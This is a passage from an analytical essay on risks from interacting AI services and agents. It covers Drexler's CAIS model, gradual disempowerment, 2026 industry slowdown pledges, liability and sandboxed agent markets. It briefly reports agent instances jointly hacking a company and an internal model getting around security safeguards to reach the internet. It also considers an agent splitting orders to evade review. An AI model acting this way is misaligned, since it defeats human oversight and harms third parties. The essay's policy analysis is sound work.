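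The danger depends on what the planning service can order. If it can order only shortlists and negotiations, the loop has too few options to do much harm, like the petrol stations' pricing software. But if it can order anything that comprehensive services offer, it could commission a lobbying campaign or have a development service build it new tools. Ngo worried about this kind of "overseer" service, which would need a broad understanding of the world to combine the other services and might have to carry out very long tasks. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. The disagreement would then be about whether such an overseer could compete.

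In sections 6.7 to 6.9, Drexler gives further reasons why a pool of services need not amount to one agent. Somebody who deals with a group can talk to one member or to that member's competitor, so treating the group as a single entity assumes a limit on communication that doesn't exist. He adds that a component that is a fixed function can't negotiate with the others or adapt to serve their purposes.

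These points hold for the firm's loop and are useful. The manager can ask a rival planning service to criticise Monday's plan, or question the negotiating service separately, and neither would be possible with one opaque agent. But the suppliers still face something that pursues profit week after week. The services can produce this without colluding, because the file coordinates them. As one commenter on the 2023 review noted, some groups of agents are not equivalent to a single maximiser, but that doesn't show that every group of services differs from one.

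Drexler doesn't claim that competition turns services back into agents, but he says in section 6.9 that combinations of services could implement any agent behaviour, up to that of a unified AGI. Evolution has also turned simple cognitive systems into powerful agents, so he thinks the unintended emergence of problematic agents "must be a real concern". He expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, which would give researchers experience with them before anything catastrophic happened. In section 14.8 he asks for further study of designs that stay stable and transparent, and of which systems could start to behave like agents.

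Short tests may not provide the experience he hopes for. *Emergence World* (2026) argues that groups of AI agents show behaviours over long periods that are absent from short runs, and that deployed agents will also meet other companies' systems, which their operators don't control. A one-week test of the firm's loop would not reveal that it tends to acquire backups. Harmful interactions can also be serious. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 many separate instances of OpenAI's agents, each with an assigned task, jointly hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days.

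### What foundation models changed

Drexler's report came out in early 2019, just before OpenAI published its language model GPT-2. He imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Developers instead train foundation models, which learn general abilities from a huge range of data. Developers then adapt these models to particular tasks with a little more training or just written instructions.

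In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that this was the main thing missing from the CAIS model. In his hypothetical example, if every task needs its own $1 trillion system, companies will automate the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. But if a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion to automate, and each one after that costs only $1 billion. Automation could therefore spread very suddenly once the general model exists.

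Barnett also concluded that the industry will be concentrated, even if thousands of different services use its products, because only a few firms can afford to train the best foundation models. He argued that most important AI systems will descend from a few models and may inherit the same flaws. He expected some specialisation to survive because small models are cheaper to run and a translation service, for example, doesn't need the breadth of an automated chief executive.

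In his own 2023 review, Drexler wrote that the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, even though the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. He pointed out that general abilities make specialisation easier, since one model can translate, summarise or write code depending on its instructions. This is a good defence of the idea that a service can know far more than its task requires. He also conceded that language models significantly weaken, but don't defeat, his argument that a unified system would be much more complicated to build than a set of services. He thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had expected, and that people would probably develop them.

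He was also less reassured by the argument that intelligent systems need not have long-term goals. Language models can acquire their abilities without such goals, but they can easily simulate a character who has them. The same model might summarise a contract or propose a plan for conquering the world, depending on its instructions.

Foundation models therefore make it much easier to switch from a service to an agent. In Drexler's original picture, a firm that wanted an agent to run its purchasing would have had to find or build a system for each ability and make them all work together. Now a developer can give one general model some tools, a file for its notes and an instruction to keep going. She can undo this just as easily by removing the file and setting a deadline. Because switching is easy in both directions, the choice depends more on what the firm gains from each arrangement.

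### How far agents have spread

Estimates of how many firms use agents vary widely. In the surveys listed in *DEMM-Bench* (2026), the share of organisations with agents in production is 57.3, 24 and 11 per cent. Trends within one survey are more informative. In the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and its 2026 study.

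Companies can use agents without giving them much freedom. PYMNTS, a business news and research outlet, found that 89 per cent of the large American companies it studied used agentic AI, but 78 per cent would limit agents to reading company directories. Only 20 per cent would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently.

Most of these agents are closer to Drexler's services than the word "agent" suggests. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, who surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 cases in depth. They found that 68 per cent of production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Practitioners deliberately limited the agents' autonomy, and reliability was their biggest challenge. The study also supports Barnett, since 70 per cent of the agents relied on instructions to an existing model instead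 of further training.

Anthropic found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, and that this hardly changed in the months before February 2026. But the length of the longest one in a thousand runs rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Across its customers' agents, 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.

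Some firms have recently become more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75 per cent either let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone or planned to allow this within a year. In August the figure was 56 per cent. The fall may partly reflect differences in who answered, but it suggests that firms don't hand over control just because they can.

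This restraint supports Drexler less than it seems to. He thought firms would have little reason to want open-ended agents, but Pan and colleagues found firms holding agents back because they weren't reliable enough. That reason will weaken as agents improve. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Gwern expected buyers to prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse, and the figures so far fit Gwern's prediction at least as well as Drexler's.

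### Description and recommendation in 2026

The table compares some of Drexler's descriptive claims with how things have turned out.

| Claim in 2019 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself | Largely right. Laboratories use AI to write code and do research for the next models. |
| Learning and use will be separate | Mostly right. A model's parameters usually stay fixed in use, although agents can keep notes. |
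| Specialised systems will provide specialised services | Wrong about the technology. Developers adapt a few general models. |
| Competition does not call for open-ended agents | Doubtful. More large firms are adopting agents, but mostly for limited tasks. |
| Broad superintelligent services will (or readily could) come before superintelligent agents | Undecided. The same models power both, so a long gap looks less likely. |

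Drexler's mistake about specialised systems barely weakens his recommendation. A developer can still give a general model a bounded task, limited permissions and a deadline, probably more easily than Drexler expected. The doubt about competition matters more. He expected developers to accept guidelines because they would lose little by keeping to services, and that still holds where agents are no better. But an owner whose agent saves her hours of work or earns her money while she sleeps gives up something by following the guidelines, and she'll need a reason to follow them that applies to her rivals too.

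The recommendation also protects people less if only some developers follow it. Ngo observed that if agents are ten times as dangerous as services, they are the bigger threat once the chance that somebody eventually builds them exceeds 10 per cent. Persuading most developers may hardly change that chance if a single remaining developer could build agents.

Drexler hoped that superintelligent advice and security services would exist before dangerous agents did. Wei Dai doubted this in the discussion of Ngo's comments. He expected services that increase risk to come first, because many of them need only narrow technical skill, while many that reduce risk need general reasoning. Foundation models partly resolve this concern, since fairly general reasoning arrived early. But a model that can reason well enough to give security advice can also power an agent, so the protective services may still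 not arrive before dangerous agents do.

His advice remains sound for a firm that can afford it, but the firm has to apply it to the connections between services as well as to each service. The firm with the weekly purchasing loop could follow it for all four services and still have built an agent. To avoid that, it would have to limit what the planning service can order, put an end date on the whole loop and have a person decide each time whether to restart it. A rival that skipped that decision would save perhaps an hour of work a week, or a full-time job if both firms' loops ran every hour.

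## What could interrupt the process

A government could require every firm to keep that decision, so that no rival would gain by skipping it. Such a rule is the most direct way to interrupt a competitive process, and governments have courts, police and armies to enforce it. But they also need a reason to protect people, and automation could weaken that reason.

### Why institutions serve people

The best-known version of this worry comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A guide for people choosing careers, 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, divides their argument into six claims, roughly as follows:

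1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve people's interests fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote, choose what to buy, and supply the labour and thought that the systems need.
3. A system that replaces people with AI needs them less and will serve them less well.
4. AI may win important roles partly because it follows instructions more ruthlessly than people do, which makes the problem worse.
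5. When one system stops serving people, the others become more likely to follow, because rich companies, for example, can influence governments.
6. People could therefore lose their influence little by little, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The argument depends mostly on the third claim. If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, a week-long general strike costs it most of a week's income, so it has a strong reason to listen to the strikers. If automation then cuts that share to 5 per cent, the government can ignore the same strike. Kulveit later summarised the central idea in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*: societies serve people mostly because people are useful to them.

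The fifth claim explains why the usual corrections might fail together. People harmed by an industry can now ask their government to regulate it. If the government depends on that industry for tax revenue, people might try to change public opinion instead, but by then AI systems working for the same companies may produce most of the news. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, adds that this could begin while people still have jobs. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but produce work that reflects human values less well, a growing share of important work will reflect those values less well.

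Kulveit and colleagues compare the automated state to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the tokens (small units of text) that AI models process, makes the same comparison. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but can't vote the government out. That makes Saudi Arabia a better warning, since people in an automated economy might also be comfortable and powerless. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil.

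The Norwegian case supports the paper's advice to pass such a tax early, while governments still need their citizens. But a government that depended on token taxes would also be a rentier state. The tax would give people more influence if the law required the government to pay part of the revenue directly to them, but a later government could repeal that law.

### Whether everyone would lose

A critic argues in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people who no longer earn wages can still own companies and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily and give people the money. The likely result is then a few people holding most of the power, rather than nobody holding any. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme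 concentration of power or a disaster caused by misalignment.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered with a historical example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He pointed out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kulveit replied that formal rights can become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. A commenter objected that the British kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss, since Charles I was beheaded and James II overthrown.

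The critic's version is less dangerous for humanity as a whole, because the remaining owners still need oxygen and would have the power to protect it. It offers everyone else little protection, because an owner whose machines grow her food does not need other people's farmland or the people who live on it.

The critic also thinks that a slow process gives people time to respond with AI's help. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck delegate more to AI, so people lose the ability to judge and find it harder to challenge the AI's decisions. The extra time helps if people notice the problem before they lose the skills to fix it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a demanding standard, under which survivors are permanently disempowered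 only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it.

A defender of Kulveit's argument offered a simple model of two teams, each made up of people and AI. Every week, the more powerful team survives and the other disappears. Team A tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. Team A wins, and its people are no longer in charge.

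This result follows from the model's assumption that any disadvantage is fatal. Suppose staying in charge reduces team B's growth rate by 1 per cent. If the losing team is eliminated after a week, B is gone almost at once. If the teams instead grow side by side, B still has about 95 per cent of its original share after the economy has grown a hundredfold. The model therefore describes a war much better than a market, and the argument needs some reason to think that peaceful competition would also eliminate teams with small disadvantages.

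Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more sociological objection. He argues that in these scenarios feedback always reinforces the danger, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects conflict, because people react to what they think a technology will do, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing control could therefore change the course of AI before anyone loses control. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the future is not necessarily safe, because that fear could also cause upheavals.

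### What a few governments could do

A few states control most of the world's economies and armies, which is why Shulman thought that leaders with honest AI advisers could stop a disaster. These states can arrest executives, cut off electricity and seize data centres. In version 1c of the Production Web, governments lose this power because firms move from strict countries to lax ones. A large country can defend against this by refusing to buy products that break its rules, wherever the firm is based. This defence works only while firms need its customers, which is another reason to act early.

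Shulman's critics can accept that governments have the power and still doubt that they will use it. The events of 2026 partly test whether they will, because the leading AI companies themselves began asking for restraint.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing powerful models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Critch's loop predicts. A company can stop for a while if it has a lead, but otherwise it expects its customers to go elsewhere.

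*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included senior staff such as OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The statement shows that people inside the companies believed they were in a bargaining failure, but it doesn't show how much a slower company would have lost.

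The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). A company gives up very little by endorsing a joint slowdown before anybody has to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. The US government had the power to bind all the American companies but didn't want to.

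OpenAI did slow down on its own that month. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI later said the pause hurt its competitive position. The pause is evidence against the strongest form of Critch's claim, that competition leaves a company no room to stop. But it followed an alarming incident at the company, and the Production Web's dangers are supposed to build up without such an incident.

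In late September, the main American laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported. The talks matter because competition with a rival abroad is the usual argument against slowing down at home. However, a channel for reporting incidents doesn't limit what either country builds, so that argument still applies for now.

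The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that by the end of the year the companies would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. In the game between the two chemical companies, this is like hiring inspectors without introducing a fine. The payoffs stay the same, but each company can see more of what the other does, and any later penalty would require that visibility.

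Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time, and that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing 11 days earlier.

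This is better evidence than OpenAI's pause that a company can choose caution, because nothing had gone wrong. But a company with that much new money can bear a short delay more easily than a struggling one. The real test is whether Anthropic keeps its waiting period if rivals gain customers during the delay. If it doesn't, competition will have undone the interruption.

Amodei also asked Congress to consider making every company wait much longer, 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop the next. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait means doing about 12 per cent of its capabilities research with the previous model, and a 90-day wait raises that to 75 per cent. Few companies would accept the longer wait if their rivals didn't. If the law required it of every company, all would move more slowly, but none would fall behind another. OpenAI similarly asked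 for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He pointed out that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb and small developers can't. A fixed cost does reduce a small firm's growth by a larger proportion. Exempting small developers would help them, but some of their models can be dangerous too, and a large company might move risky work into small companies.

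*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan, reported that no new laws were passed in the 11 weeks between Amodei's first and second calls for a slower pace. By then, companies had shown that they could slow down briefly on their own, but no government had yet required any of them to do so.

### Making it cheaper to wait

Lawmakers could also change what companies gain by being fast. A trading halt, like the one in the Flash Crash, does this briefly by stopping everyone at once when a price falls too fast. It therefore suits only sudden, measurable failures.

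A speed limit applies all the time. Some economists have proposed that stock exchanges collect orders over a short interval and process them together, so that a trader gains nothing by being a millionth of a second faster. A marketplace for AI agents could do something similar. The contractor who read every proposal before sending it lost most of her jobs because customers' assistants favoured whichever proposal came first. If the marketplace held all proposals for an hour and then delivered them in random order, she could spend 50 minutes checking hers without being at a disadvantage.

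This removes the advantage of being first, but a business can still gain by sending more proposals. If a rival's software writes 500 in that hour and the contractor can read only five, she will still fall behind. To protect her, the marketplace would also have to limit how many proposals each business could send, or charge for each one. The wait would also be a problem for customers who need help quickly, such as somebody with a burst pipe.

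### Making harm expensive

Liability can make a company take into account the harm it does to others. In the earlier example of 300 chemical companies, each one gained $4 million by dropping its safeguards and did only about $3.3 million of harm to its own owner. But it did the same harm to each of the 299 other owners, for a total of $1 billion. A company that had to pay for all of that harm would keep its safeguards.

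More generally, a company that pays for the harm to everybody compares its gain *g* with *H* instead of *H*/*N*, so its reason to be careful no longer shrinks as the number of companies grows. In this example, even a weak court would be enough to make the company keep its safeguards, because it only has to expect to pay more than $4 million, or 0.4 per cent of the harm.

People killed in a catastrophe can't sue, and no company could pay for damage on that scale, so the most a company faces is bankruptcy. Liability for extreme risks therefore has to apply before the harm occurs, for example through fines for dropping safeguards or compulsory insurance whose price rises with the risk. An insurer or regulator would then have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened and show which of 300 companies contributed to that risk.

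### Letting rivals agree

Competition authorities might treat a joint slowdown as a cartel, so a government could let companies submit a safety agreement for approval in advance. The authority might allow shared tests and a common waiting period, but forbid the companies to discuss prices or divide up customers. It should probably also set an end date, because companies that regularly coordinate their research learn a lot about one another, which makes it easier to collude on prices.

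Approval only permits an agreement, and the companies still have to trust one another to keep it. Critch's work on cooperation technology addresses this problem, partly through open-source game theory, which studies programs that can read each other's code before they choose. An AI at one chemical company could commit to keeping the safeguards if it can prove from the code of a competitor's AI that the other will keep them too. If both AIs have this rule and can complete the proof, neither can gain by secretly planning to defect. In practice, a company would also have to prove that the code it showed was the code it ran, and proving things about large neural networks is very hard.

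Christiano preferred studying existing institutions to multi-agent research, and Shulman's confidence in single-single alignment leaves less for such research to do. The events of 2026 support them in one respect, because the laboratories had little trouble finding an agreement they could all praise but had nobody to enforce it. But the employees who signed the July statement thought the technical tools for pacing research didn't exist yet either. A government can't enforce a waiting period if it can't tell whether a company is secretly using a new model, so Critch's kind of research could still help check compliance.

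Another proposal for improving cooperation is to give each person an AI representative. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that a corporation can design its AI systems to share information and work towards one plan, while the representatives of a million people all have different aims. They might defend each owner well and still fail to organise a boycott.

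### Markets with walls

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose rules for whole markets of AI agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), they classify such markets by whether they were designed deliberately and how easily effects pass between them and the human economy. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), they consider the possibility that general intelligence first appears in a group of agents with complementary skills, which is close to Drexler's picture. They propose keeping such agents in sandboxed markets with audits, reputation systems and limits on what can pass in or out.

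If no money or goods can leave the agents' market, a crash inside it is harmless, but the agents can't buy the materials a manager needs. A partly open market could let small orders through automatically and hold orders above $100,000 for a person to approve. Somebody would have to watch for an agent that split a large order into 50 small ones to avoid review. Marketplaces also compete with one another, so an operator that earns a fee on every deal has a reason to restrict trade with the outside less than its rivals do.

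Who can enforce the rules depends on who runs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings:

| Setting | Who governs the agents | What this means for stopping a harmful interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | It can change or stop every agent involved. |
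| Federated governance | Several organisations under agreed rules | Each can stop its own agents but needs the others for the rest. |
| Open environment | No central authority | People need public infrastructure and collective action. |

The Production Web moves from the safer of these settings to the more dangerous. Each company starts by automating its own management, where it can still stop everything, and problems arise when the companies' systems deal with one another. A government that wanted to use Tomašev and colleagues' proposal would have to put barriers in place before most trade moved to open environments.

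### What services make possible

Drexler's services would make many of these measures easier to apply. In the weekly purchasing loop, the planning service writes its plan to a file, which an auditor could examine before the purchasing service reads it. One large agent that both planned and bought might leave no such record. End dates also help, because a service with an end date stops unless somebody renews it. People who are busy or unsure often do nothing, which would leave an open-ended agent running.

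Anthropic's 14-day wait depends on keeping the finished model separate from the research that will use it, as Drexler recommended. This separation lets the company hold the model back while staff examine it. A system that continually rewrote itself would have no point at which it was finished but not yet in use.

These points are useful only to someone with the authority to stop the work and a reason to do it. The manager of the purchasing loop has the authority, but the loop earns her money. The workers at her supplier's factory may have an excellent reason, but they can't see the plan. An insurer that had to pay for injuries at the factory could have both, because it could demand to read the plan each week and refuse cover if the orders depended on dangerous conditions. A regulator could also have both, provided that its government didn't get most of its income from the industry.

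### Whether abundance would help

All these measures are easier to adopt if rivals want to cooperate, and Drexler thinks AI can give them more reason to. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argued that when total resources are about to grow enormously, people should worry less about increasing their share and more about losing the gains everyone could have. A person who becomes a thousand times richer gains a great deal, and doubling her wealth after that adds much less.

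Suppose two equal powers can either share the world's resources or fight for them. Each has *x* times what it needs to survive. The winner of a fight takes everything except the bare minimum, which the loser keeps. If the value of resources grows with their logarithm, and having the bare minimum is worth zero, a power should fight only if its chance of winning *p* satisfies:

*p* > log(*x*) / log(2*x* − 1)

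| Growth in resources | Each power's resources, as a multiple of the minimum | Chance of winning needed to justify a fight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 78% |
| 1,000-fold | 10,000 | 93% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 10,000,000 | 96% |

So abundance makes a gamble on total victory less attractive, even if the fighting destroys nothing. But a leader who cares only about her country's share of the total gets half by cooperating and nearly all of it by winning, so she'll fight whenever her chance of winning is better than about 50 per cent, no matter how much the total grows. Leaders often care about shares, because a rival with twice as many weapons is dangerous however rich both countries are.

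Abundance also comes after the race that produces it, and Critch expected competition to do the most damage early on. Until the wealth arrives, promising it helps only if the powers believe they will receive a share. Drexler's later essays therefore matter as much as the talk. They discuss strong defences and inspections that would reveal a violation without exposing other secrets. If those worked, a country could be safe without being ahead, and its government would have less reason to exempt its own companies from the rules.
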